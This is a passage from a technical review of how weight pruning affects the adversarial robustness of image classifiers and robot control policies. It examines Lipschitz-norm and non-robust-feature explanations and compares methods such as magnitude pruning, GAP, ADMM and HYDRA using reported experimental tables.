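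The paper also lists a "sweet spot" for each method, the sparsity that gives the best average of performance with and without an attack. A value of 1 means the same reward as the dense policy.

| Robot | Pruning method | Sweet spot | Reward without attack | Average reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Magnitude | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Hopper | Random | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Walker2d | Magnitude | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
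| Walker2d | Random | 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| HalfCheetah | Magnitude | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 85% | 0.90 | 1.35 |

Several of these sparsities conflict with the paper's description of the results. For example, the best sparsity for magnitude pruning in Walker2d is 70%, well past the point where the paper reports a collapse. The turning points are therefore only approximate. The gains are also somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of many sparsities after testing favours lucky results.

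In Walker2d, magnitude pruning seems to have produced a better controller rather than a more robust one. Reward rose by 33% without an attack and by 24% under attack, so the gap between the two rewards, which the theorem bounds, probably widened. The Hopper and HalfCheetah results fit the theory better, since reward under attack rose by about a quarter while reward without an attack hardly changed.

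Random pruning gave the highest average reward under attack on all three robots, although Pedley and colleagues call it the least reliable method. This would fit an explanation based on norms, because random pruning removes more large weights. However, the sparsities differ between methods, and Pedley and colleagues report no measurements of L̃ along the pruning curve. The experiments show that some pruned policies resist attacks better, but they don't establish that smaller norms are the reason.

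### Random masks in the theorem of Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues' theorem for deep classifiers also starts from a product of layer norms, but it bounds an average over random masks. It holds the weights fixed and assumes that each one is kept or pruned at random, independently of its size and of the other weights. The expected local Lipschitz constant is then at most c · (1 − η), where c is computed from the unpruned weights and η rises with the sparsity of each layer.

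In the proof, η comes from the chance that every neuron in the last hidden layer outputs zero. In that case, the network's scores no longer depend on the input, and its Lipschitz constant is zero. This is very unlikely in a network of any substantial size. The last hidden layer of LeNet-300-100, for example, has 100 neurons with 300 inputs each. If the layer is 90% sparse and each input has a 50% chance of already being zero, the expression in the proof gives a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, so the guaranteed reduction is negligible.

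A simpler calculation gives a much larger reduction under the same assumptions. If each weight has a 90% chance of removal, the expected squared Frobenius norm falls to a tenth of its original value, and the expected norm to at most 32%. Random pruning of fixed weights therefore lowers this upper bound substantially. But Guo and colleagues removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest, so their experiments met neither assumption.

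### A lower bound without a more robust network

The surrogate bound counts only the sizes of the weights, while a network's true sensitivity also depends on their signs. A positive and a negative weight can cancel each other's effect, and pruning one of them removes the cancellation. The smallest example is a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

[[1, 1], [1, −1]] becomes [[1, 1], [1, 0]]

| | Before pruning | After pruning |
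|---|---|---|
| Contribution to L̃ | 2 | 1.73 |
| True l2 operator norm | 1.41 | 1.62 |

The layer's contribution to L̃ falls by 13%, but its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change, rises by 14%. Magnitude pruning can have this effect too. The weights in this example all have the same absolute value, but if the −1 were −0.9, it would be the smallest in magnitude, and removing it would raise the operator norm from 1.43 to 1.62.

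If this layer computed the average action of one of the policies above, an attacker with the same l2 budget could change that action more after pruning than before. The theorem would still be correct, because the larger change would remain below the upper bound, but it doesn't imply the paper's claim that pruning "never makes the policy less robust".

Choosing another norm doesn't remove the problem in networks with several layers. Suppose two hidden neurons both copy the input x and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is x − x = 0, so no attack can change it. Pruning one of the two output weights makes the output x or −x, which an attacker can change by changing x.

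A further difficulty for classifiers is that smaller weights can also mean smaller margins. Halving every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without biases divides the Lipschitz constant by eight, but it also divides every score and margin by eight. Every input keeps its original classification, and the smallest perturbation that changes it stays the same. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) argues that small weight norms increase robustness by keeping the local Lipschitz constant small, but the halved network has smaller norms and is no more robust.

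The norm explanation fits control policies somewhat better. A policy with a fixed amount of random variation in its actions becomes harder to influence when all its average actions shrink. But the robot's motors also push less hard, so it may move badly or not at all.

Retraining further weakens the link between pruning and norms. The theorem compares the network immediately before and after a cut, but the surviving weights can grow again in later training. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe pruning during training as a force that counteracts the growth. *REST* (2020), a method for producing small, robust networks for sleep monitoring, targets the norms directly by retraining the pruned network with a penalty meant to bring each layer's operator norm to 1. If such a network is more robust, the cause may be the penalty rather than sparsity.

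### Measured norms and Lipschitz constants

Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks*, estimated Lipschitz constants for ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The estimate was 7.27 × 10¹⁸ for the dense network, but at 50% sparsity it was 8.95 × 10²⁰ with one pruning method and 6.62 × 10²⁷ with another. Both methods prune before or early in training, so the remaining weights had time to grow. A third method, Edge-popup, gave a much lower estimate of 2.92 × 10¹¹. It learns which of the network's random starting weights to keep but never trains them, which may be why its estimate stayed low.

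Nearly all the pruning methods that Ayle and colleagues tested improved accuracy under an l∞ FGSM attack, but not under an l2 version. Some networks scored better under FGSM even though their estimated Lipschitz constants had risen. This is only weak evidence against smaller norms as a general explanation, because FGSM is not a strong attack and Lipschitz estimates this large are a poor guide to how a network responds to real images.

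Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, show that a product of layer norms can greatly overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. They pruned a small digit classifier to 95% sparsity by magnitude and retrained it without losing accuracy. For one of its ten output scores, the product gave an l∞ Lipschitz constant of 691.5. The true constant was between 84.2, a lower bound from sampled inputs, and 88.3, an upper bound from a tighter method. The product was therefore about eight times too large, and could have fallen substantially without any change in the true constant. They did not report the same figures for the dense network, so their results don't show whether pruning made the classifier more or less sensitive.

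*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) provides more favourable evidence from two pruning methods designed to preserve robustness, HARP and grouped kernel pruning. Both controlled operator norms in ResNet18 better than simpler pruning methods did, although neither is designed to do so. HARP's advantage may come partly from adversarial training, since the comparison network had only standard training, but grouped kernel pruning doesn't use it. These results link robust pruning methods to controlled norms, but the comparisons are between pruned networks, so they don't show that pruning brings the norms below those of a dense network.

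*Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training* (2020) also reports a Lipschitz constant that rises with sparsity. That constant describes how smoothly the training loss changes as the weights change, so the finding isn't evidence about attacks on inputs.

A direct test of the explanation would measure the norms, margins and robustness of the same network over a range of sparsities, and none of these measurements does that. Norms may also matter less when pruning is extreme. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) argues that at high sparsity the condition number, which describes how unevenly a weight matrix stretches different inputs, becomes more important.

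### Certified robustness of pruned classifiers

Pruning can also make a network's robustness easier to prove. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget can change how the network classifies an image. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

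One simple way to verify a network is to pass intervals through it. If each input to a layer can vary by up to r in either direction, each output can vary by at most |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For the layer [[1, 1], [1, −1]], varying the inputs by up to 0.1 can change each output by up to 0.2. Pruning the −1 reduces the second output's maximum change to 0.1. As with L̃, removing a weight can narrow these intervals but never widen them.

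Narrower intervals also reduce the number of unstable neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. If its interval lies wholly on one side of zero, the neuron acts as a linear function and is easy to analyse. If the interval crosses zero, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier must either use a looser approximation or examine the two cases separately. Each neuron examined this way can double the number of combinations to check. Li and colleagues found that the share of unstable neurons generally fell as sparsity rose.

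They tested this on a seven-layer convolutional network. In each of 16 rounds, they removed a fifth of the remaining weights in the convolutional layers, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. They allowed the verifier 300 seconds for each of 200 images, and reported results for the pruned network with the highest verified accuracy. The table gives their results for magnitude pruning on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 2/255. Certified training minimises a proven bound on the worst-case loss, rather than the loss on perturbations that an attack finds.

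| Training | Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 0% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 278.9 |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 97% | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135.3 |
| Certified | 0% | 54.1% | Not reported | 43.0% | 6.68 |
| Certified | 87% | 61.0% | Not reported | 50.1% | 6.65 |

After adversarial training, pruning raised verified accuracy by 22 percentage points but lowered accuracy under attack by 13. The dense network's true robust accuracy lies between 1.5% and 68.6%, and the pruned network's between 23.5% and 55.4%. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show which network is more robust. Verifying the dense network took nearly all the time allowed per image, which suggests that the verifier often ran out of time. Pruning clearly made proofs easier to find, but it lowered clean accuracy by 20 points.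 Li and colleagues explain this trade-off by noting that a network with only stable neurons would be a linear function, too simple to classify the images well.

The results with certified training are better evidence of a real gain, because clean and verified accuracy both rose. But they rose by almost the same amount, 6.9 and 7.1 points, and verification was no faster. The improvement may therefore come mainly from classifying more images correctly rather than from being less sensitive to perturbations. At the larger perturbation budget of 8/255, magnitude pruning raised verified accuracy only from 29.3% to 29.8%. A version with an added penalty on unstable neurons reached 31.5% at 49% sparsity.

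The gain also depends on how one trains the network after each round of pruning. In Li and colleagues' experiments, resetting the surviving weights to their starting values always worked better than fine-tuning them, and the fine-tuned networks tended to collapse by the third round. Li and colleagues also pruned a larger network once on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and then fine-tuned it. Verified accuracy was about 49% for both the dense network and the network at 90% sparsity, and 45.56% at 95% sparsity.

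## Pruning fragile features: the explanation by non-robust features

Another explanation for the benefits of moderate pruning depends on which input patterns a network's weights respond to, rather than on how large the weights are. A network may rely on details of an image that predict its label well but that an attacker can easily reverse, and pruning may remove the weights that respond to them. There is good evidence that such details exist, and studies of methods that search for them report more robust pruned networks. The evidence that magnitude pruning removes them is much weaker.

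### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

The idea comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, their definitions are:

useful feature: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

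robust feature: E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but an attacker can make that average negative. For example, a texture might agree with the label by 0.5 on average. If an attacker can shift its value by 0.8, the average falls to −0.3, and the texture points to the wrong class. Natural training does not discourage the use of such a feature, because using any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss.

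To test whether networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed each training image so that a normally trained network assigned it to a different class. They then labelled the image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
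|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the random version, robust features may have helped a little, because the perturbation can link them weakly to the new label. That can't explain the accuracy in the last row. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will misclassify ordinary dogs. The networks must have learned from the small perturbations, and what they learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

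Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Natural training on these images produced a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack. Removing features from the data can therefore make a network more robust, and the pruning hypothesis holds that removing weights has the same effect. But not every adversarial example exploits non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite some that another researcher constructed without using them.

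### A method that looks for fragile features

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, look for fragility inside the network. They measure how far an attack moves the output z of each hidden neuron or channel:

vulnerability = E | z(x) − z(x + δ) |

If an attack on an image changes one neuron's output from 2.0 to 2.1 and another's from 0.5 to 1.3, their vulnerabilities on that image are 0.1 and 0.8. The method averages these values over the network and adds the average to the adversarial training loss as a penalty. It also learns a probability of keeping each neuron or channel, so as to reduce the loss on attacked images.

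Madaan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. They report that it improves both robustness and clean accuracy with a fraction of the dense network's weights, and attribute the improvement to less vulnerable features.

The formula for this vulnerability ignores the label, so it measures something slightly different from non-robustness in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. A neuron's output can change a great deal and still point to the right class. The measure also depends on scale. In a ReLU network, halving a neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights halves its vulnerability without changing the network's outputs, so a low value doesn't prove that a feature is robust.

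### Are small weights the fragile ones?

Madaan and colleagues' method uses attacks to decide what to remove. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) points out that magnitude pruning cannot take robustness into account when it selects weights. Magnitude pruning could still remove fragile features by accident if those features depended on small weights.

A theoretical model that Ilyas and colleagues use shows when this would happen. Each input comes from one of two bell-shaped distributions, with averages μ and −μ. If the noise is independent across pixels, the best classifier gives a pixel the weight μ/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of that pixel's noise. A pixel can therefore get a large weight either because it differs strongly between the classes or because it varies very little within them.

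Suppose μ is 0.3 for pixel A and 0.05 for pixel B, and an attacker can shift each pixel by 0.1. The attacker can reverse B on average but not A, so B is the fragile feature. The table shows the results when the noise is 0.3 in A and either 0.3 or 0.05 in B.

| Noise in B | Weights of A and B | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 and 0.56 (dense) | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.33 and 0 (smaller weight removed) | 84.1% | 74.8% |
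| 0.05 | 3.33 and 20 (dense) | 92.1% | 40.7% |
| 0.05 | 0 and 20 (smaller weight removed) | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.05 | 3.33 and 0 (larger weight removed) | 84.1% | 74.8% |

When the two pixels are equally noisy, the fragile pixel, B, has the smaller weight, so magnitude pruning removes it and robust accuracy rises by about a point. When B is less noisy, it has six times the weight of the robust pixel, A, so magnitude pruning removes A and robust accuracy falls by 25 points. Clean accuracy is the same whichever pixel remains, so measuring it does not reveal the difference in robustness.

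In a deep network, weight size is an even less direct guide to which features are fragile. The rescaling that changes a neuron's vulnerability also changes which weights are smallest, without changing the function the network computes. Each feature may also depend on many weights that each contribute to several features.

*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that pruning can improve generalisation by eliminating "spurious, low-magnitude weights" that contribute to overfitting. The experiment removed the smallest weights without retraining and measured performance on unaltered validation images, so it doesn't show whether those weights helped an attacker. An overfitted pattern also differs from a non-robust feature, because the pattern predicts labels only in the training data, whereas the feature predicts them in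 new images too.

The two explanations therefore differ on clean accuracy, which should stay the same or rise if pruning removes overfitted patterns, but fall if it removes useful but fragile features, unless other features can make up for the loss. In the Imagenette test by Merkle and colleagues, clean accuracy rose slightly at the sparsities where robust accuracy also improved, which fits reduced overfitting better. Merkle and colleagues offer another intuition, that adversarial examples exploit "blind spots" where training data are scarce.

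The single-filter test by Guo and colleagues fits the fragile-feature explanation better. Removing certain filters improved accuracy under FGSM, but removing most of these also lowered clean accuracy, so they seem to have helped with ordinary images. However, FGSM is a single-step attack, and the test removed whole filters one at a time, not small weights.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data containing 70 known non-robust features and recorded which features each model failed to represent. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 in every setting, while the naturally trained model dropped none in two of the settings. The experiment pruned no weights, and the "sparsity" that varied between settings is how often features are absent from the data. It does show that a model can selectively discard fragile features when its training loss includes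 attacks, and that natural training may leave them all in place.

### Removing the weights with the largest adversarial gradients

O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022) make the most direct comparison with magnitude pruning in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*. Their method, GAP, calculates the gradient of the loss on attacked training images with respect to each weight. It removes the weights with the largest positive gradients, which are the ones where an increase would raise the loss most.

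The experiments compared GAP with random pruning, magnitude pruning and gradient pruning, which removes the weights that least affect the loss on clean images, on four naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks. Compression ratios ranged from 2x to 32x, or 50% to 96.9% sparsity. Each network was pruned once, retrained for 40 epochs, and then attacked with ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

In ResNet20, GAP removed many more large weights than gradient pruning did and kept many more small ones, so the weights with large adversarial gradients were not mainly small. If a large adversarial gradient indicates a fragile feature, magnitude pruning would leave many such features in place.

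However, the gradient is an imperfect guide to how removing a weight will change the loss. To a first approximation, setting a weight w with gradient g to zero changes the loss by −w·g. With a gradient of 0.2, removing a weight of 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.1, but removing a weight of −0.5 raises it by 0.1. GAP ranks weights by g alone, so it treats both as equally good to remove.

No pruning method made the networks robust enough to defend against attacks aimed at the pruned network itself. As the compression ratio rose, robustness increased slightly in ResNet20 and fluctuated in the other three networks. When GAP removed the same share of weights from every layer, it gave the highest robust accuracy of any method in ResNet20 and VGG at 2x compression, but the networks failed to learn the task in every other case. The weights that help an attacker may therefore be hard to separate from those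 the network needs, although 40 epochs may also have been too few to recover from losing so many large weights.

### Attacks made on the dense network

GAP did much better against images crafted on the dense network. When it ranked the weights of all layers together, accuracy on these images stayed close to clean accuracy at every compression ratio. This seems to support the fragile-feature explanation, because Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer when two networks share non-robust features. They trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

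But random pruning, which doesn't select fragile features, also gave high accuracy on transferred images at low compression ratios. A large enough change to the network may be all it takes to spoil an attack designed for the original. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues conclude that GAP changes the set of adversarial examples but doesn't eliminate it. They made the attacked images from training data, which they also used to choose weights in GAP and to retrain the networks, so accuracy on new images could be lower.

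Other transfer tests suggest that pruned networks keep many of the weaknesses of dense ones. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) made adversarial images on a dense ResNet50, tested them on pruned and unpruned networks of other architectures, and found that pruning made no significant difference. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) tested universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images. Perturbations made on networks pruned with one method were about half as harmful to the full network as those made on networks pruned with another. Transfer largely disappeared only when the training also mixed images together and blanked out parts of them, so the training may have mattered more than the pruning.

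Pruning can also help against transferred attacks by removing features that are useless rather than fragile. *Task dependent Deep LDA pruning of neural networks* (2018) removed filters unrelated to the classification task and tested the networks on adversarial images crafted on a separate ResNet50. Pruning improved accuracy on these images, though less clearly under FGSM than under a stronger attack. Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features as ones that help predict the label, so features that don't help are outside their definition.

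### Image frequency as an indirect measure

Fine textures and sharp edges in an image correspond to high spatial frequencies, and broad shapes to low ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) cites findings that naturally trained networks are most sensitive to medium and high frequencies, whereas adversarially trained networks are sensitive to low-frequency noise. If pruning removed fragile features, one might expect it to make a naturally trained network less sensitive to high frequencies.

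*A Winning Hand* (2021) added noise of one frequency at a time to images and recorded the errors of a convolutional network with 80% of its weights pruned. The effect of pruning on these errors depended on the pruning method or the pattern of sparsity it produced, which is evidence against a general effect of having fewer weights. These tests are only indirect evidence about adversarial robustness, because noise of a fixed frequency isn't optimized to make the network fail, as an attack is.

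*Robust filter pruning guided by deep frequency-features for edge intelligence* (2024) uses frequency to choose which filters to remove. It reports a 14.1% improvement in robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a VGG16 network with a pruning ratio of 90%. According to Piras and colleagues, this method uses adversarial training before and after pruning. Of the 26 methods in their survey, 11 rank weights or filters by an importance score, as HYDRA does, and seven use magnitude alone. The success of a score-based method shows that the choice of weights can matter, but not that the smallest weights are the right ones to remove. *Beyond Pruning Criteria* (2024) argues that retraining and the share of weights removed from each layer influence robustness more than the choice of weights does.

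### When robust features disappear too

Under the hypothesis, robustness should fall at extreme sparsity because pruning starts to remove robust features as well. If fragile features go first, the network should lose clean accuracy before or along with its robustness. But in several experiments, including those of Merkle and colleagues on a ResNet18 and Wang and colleagues on a digit classifier, heavily pruned networks lost much of their robustness while keeping their clean accuracy.

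Very sparse networks may come to depend more on non-robust features, which are enough to classify clean images. Alternatively, the features may stay much the same while the margins shrink. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues offers a way to test this explanation. A researcher could prune a network to several sparsities, make a set of relabelled images with each version, and train a new network on each set. If moderate pruning removes non-robust features, a new network trained on images from a moderately pruned network should classify ordinary photographs less accurately. If extreme pruning leaves mainly non-robust features, training on images from a very sparse network should still give fairly good accuracy.

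Input gradients, which measure how the network's output changes with each pixel, offer another way to test this explanation. In Ilyas and colleagues' theoretical model, training against attacks can bring the gradient closer to the direction that separates the class averages. In the two-pixel example with unequal noise, removing the fragile pixel also does this, while magnitude pruning turns the gradient further away. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues measured accuracy but neither of these effects, even in their sparsest networks, and they say confirming a feature-based explanation would take further experiments.

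## Adversarially trained classifiers: pruning a large network or training a small one

Adversarially trained classifiers have considerable robustness at ordinary perturbation budgets, so the effect of sparsity is easier to measure in them than in naturally trained ones. Moderate pruning often changes their robust accuracy by only a percentage point or two, while very high sparsity usually lowers it much more. Pruning a large network tends to give a more robust classifier than training a network of the same final size from scratch. This seems to be partly because large networks are easier to train. Some small networks can represent a robust classifier, but adversarial training from random weights rarely finds it.

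### Pruning during adversarial training

In 2019, Ye, Xu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, combined adversarial training and pruning in one procedure. They used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a constrained problem into easier steps. For each layer, the procedure stores the weights θ, a sparse copy z, and a correction u that builds up while the two differ. It repeats three steps:

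1. Train θ on attacked images to minimise the adversarial loss plus (ρ/2)·‖θ − z + u‖². The added term pulls the weights towards the sparse copy, and ρ sets its strength.
2. Set z to θ + u, with all but the largest entries replaced by zeros.
3. Increase u in proportion to the remaining gap, θ − z.

The weights that the procedure will remove therefore shrink while the others adapt to their loss.

In their main experiments, Ye and colleagues removed the same share of whole filters from every layer. They measure a network's size by a width factor w, which multiplies the number of filters or neurons in each layer. Halving w leaves about a quarter of the weights, because most layers lose half their inputs as well as half their outputs. The table compares networks pruned from w = 16 with networks trained adversarially from scratch at the pruned width. The figures are robust accuracy under PGD,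 at an l∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Width | Approximate sparsity relative to w = 16 | MNIST, from scratch | MNIST, pruned | CIFAR-10 ResNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10 ResNet, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 94.65% | – | 49.31% | – |
| 8 | 75% | 93.51% | 95.44% | 47.28% | 48.00% |
| 4 | 94% | 91.38% | 94.77% | 44.99% | 47.19% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 11.35% | 89.95% | 42.45% | 42.86% |
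| 1 | 99.6% | 11.35% | 87.79% | 34.40% | 37.99% |

On MNIST, robust accuracy rises by less than a point at 75% sparsity and falls by about seven points at 99.6%. On CIFAR-10, it falls as soon as pruning begins, slowly at first and then steeply. At every width, the pruned network is more robust than the one trained from scratch, but on CIFAR-10 the difference is only 0.4 to 3.6 points.

Ye and colleagues reported each network's results from the point in training where its average loss on clean and attacked test images was lowest. This probably inflates all the figures slightly. It also hides much of any robust overfitting, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether pruning reduces such overfitting.

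### Too few weights, or a failed search?

The two smallest MNIST networks failed completely when trained from scratch. Their accuracy was 11.35%, which is what a network scores if it answers "1" for every test image. The smallest architecture must still have enough weights for strong robustness, because it reached 92.16% robust accuracy with about 13,000 weights when Ye and colleagues pruned it from a network with w = 8. They nevertheless conclude that the smallest network lacks the capacity for it.

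Ye and colleagues also suggest an explanation that fits this result better, which is that larger networks converge well while small ones get stuck at saddle points, where the loss is locally flat but not at a minimum. To test whether better starting weights would help, they trained the smallest network ten times with each combination of three optimisers and seven ways of choosing those weights. Average accuracy stayed at 11.35% in 19 of the 21 combinations.

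In one of the two exceptions, one run out of ten succeeded. An appendix in the preprint of *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) reports an average robust accuracy of 19.02% for that combination. If the nine failed runs each scored 11.35%, the successful one reached about 88%, roughly the same as the network pruned from w = 16.

Capacity still seems to matter on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues pruned ResNets of four widths down to w = 1, and all four ended with robust accuracy between 37.78% and 38.01%. Starting with a larger network made almost no difference, as one would expect if networks of this size had reached their maximum robust accuracy. However, all four were pruned with the same method, and another method might do better. Theoretical lower bounds on the number of parameters address this question more directly.

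### Starting weights and trained weights

A small network pruned from a large one can either keep its trained weights or reset them to their values before training. The idea of resetting them comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can match the full network when trained alone from the same starting weights.

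Ye and colleagues tested inherited starting weights on MNIST. At w = 1 and w = 2, six of seven attempts failed. The exception, a w = 2 network that inherited its starting weights from a w = 8 network, reached 90.19% robust accuracy. At w = 4 and w = 8, all three attempts succeeded, with robust accuracy 0.3 to 3.3 points higher than training from scratch. The abstract's claim that small networks cannot become robust "even with inherited initialization" is therefore too strong.

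*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* reports that winning tickets exist in adversarial training. Its procedure trains the network on attacked images for one epoch, removes the smallest weights across all layers, resets the rest to their starting values, and repeats. The resulting sparse network then goes through full adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD at 8/255.

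| Sparsity | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.40% | 44.68% |
| 60% | 47.99% | 45.56% |
| 80% | 48.19% | 45.16% |
| 90% | 47.36% | 45.15% |
| 95% | 39.35% | 40.10% |

Robust accuracy in both VGG16 and ResNet18 changes little up to 90% sparsity and then drops sharply. VGG16 gains up to 0.9 points before the drop, while ResNet18 never exceeds its dense version.

The paper attributes its disagreement with Ye and colleagues mainly to how the two procedures distribute pruning across layers. Ye and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer, which can turn a small layer into a bottleneck. The paper ranks all weights together, which lets a small layer keep more of them. The networks also differed greatly in size. At w = 1, the first layer of the MNIST network had only two filters, whereas a ResNet18 at 90% sparsity still has about a million weights. The results are compatible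 because the failures occurred in networks that rarely trained successfully from any starting weights.

*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* also tested inherited trained weights, by pruning adversarially trained networks once, with four methods, and retraining them on attacked images. The abstract claims that sparsity "will not hurt but improve robustness", but the results differed between datasets. On CIFAR-10, only 4 of 31 pruned networks had higher robust accuracy than their dense version, and the largest gain was half a point. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, 14 of 19 had higher robust accuracy. The clearest case there was a ResNet18 pruned by magnitude across all layers, whose robust accuracy rose from 14.43% to 17.26% at 90% sparsity while clean accuracy held steady. A reduction in robust overfitting is one possible explanation for this gain.

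For three of the four pruning methods, networks that kept their trained weights almost always did better than networks with the same structure and new random weights. With the fourth, filter pruning, keeping the trained weights helped little or not at all. The researchers fixed the structure in advance for filter pruning, whereas the other three methods used the trained weights to determine it.

A further experiment in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* complicates the link between sparsity and robustness. The trained weights of a winning ticket were copied back into the large network, and the pruned weights were reset to their initial values. When the whole network was then trained for a fixed number of epochs, VGG16's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.68% to about 47.5%, while ResNet18's changed by half a percentage point or less.

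The final network in this experiment is dense, so zero weights can't have caused the VGG16 gain. The paper attributes the gain to weights being closer to zero, which fits the weight-norm explanation. But adding a penalty to push a large network's weights towards sparsity did not work. Training a small network first may have given the large one a better starting point.

### HYDRA: learning which weights to keep

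Ye and colleagues trained the weights on attacked images but still removed the smallest ones. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, used attacked images to choose which weights to remove as well. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the dense network adversarially.
2. Give each weight a score proportional to its value: s = √(6/n) · θ / max|θ|, where n is the number of inputs that feed each neuron or filter and the maximum is taken over the layer.
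3. Hold the weights fixed and train the scores for 20 epochs to minimise the adversarial loss. Each prediction uses only the k weights with the largest absolute scores.
4. Remove the remaining weights for good, and retrain the surviving ones on attacked images for 100 epochs.

In the third step, each weight is either kept or pruned, and this choice has no useful gradient, so HYDRA computes the gradient as if the mask changed smoothly with the scores. It updates every score, including those of currently pruned weights, so a weight can return if including it would lower the loss.

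At the start, the scores rank the weights within each layer by magnitude, so the first mask is the one magnitude pruning would choose, but training then changes it. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, HYDRA would also begin by keeping the fragile pixel if it had the larger weight, but should then switch to the robust pixel, which gives a lower loss under attack. In real networks, Sehwag and colleagues found that HYDRA removed the very smallest weights but also removed some large weights and kept smaller ones instead.

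The table shows VGG16's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its robust accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255 with ten restarts. The dense network had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy. All the networks were also trained on 500,000 extra images with automatically assigned labels.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |
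| Magnitude pruning | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning in robust accuracy grows from 1.8 points at 90% sparsity to 7.6 at 99%. But even with its better choice of weights, HYDRA is ten points below the dense network at 99%. That gap may be due to having too few weights left, although badly conditioned weight matrices could also contribute at such high sparsity.

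The initial scores strongly affect robust accuracy. At 90% sparsity, networks whose scores started at random reached about 45%, slightly below the sparse network trained from scratch. But at 99% sparsity they reached 36.4% to 36.8%, more than magnitude pruning did. Learned scores can therefore help when few weights remain, even if they don't start from the magnitude ranking.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared HYDRA with the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues, starting from the same trained dense VGG16, which had a robust accuracy of 44.2%. At 90% sparsity, robust accuracy was 45.1% with HYDRA and 44.4% with ADMM. At 99% sparsity, it was 37.9% with HYDRA and 34.1% with ADMM. Both methods reduced clean accuracy, even at 90% sparsity.

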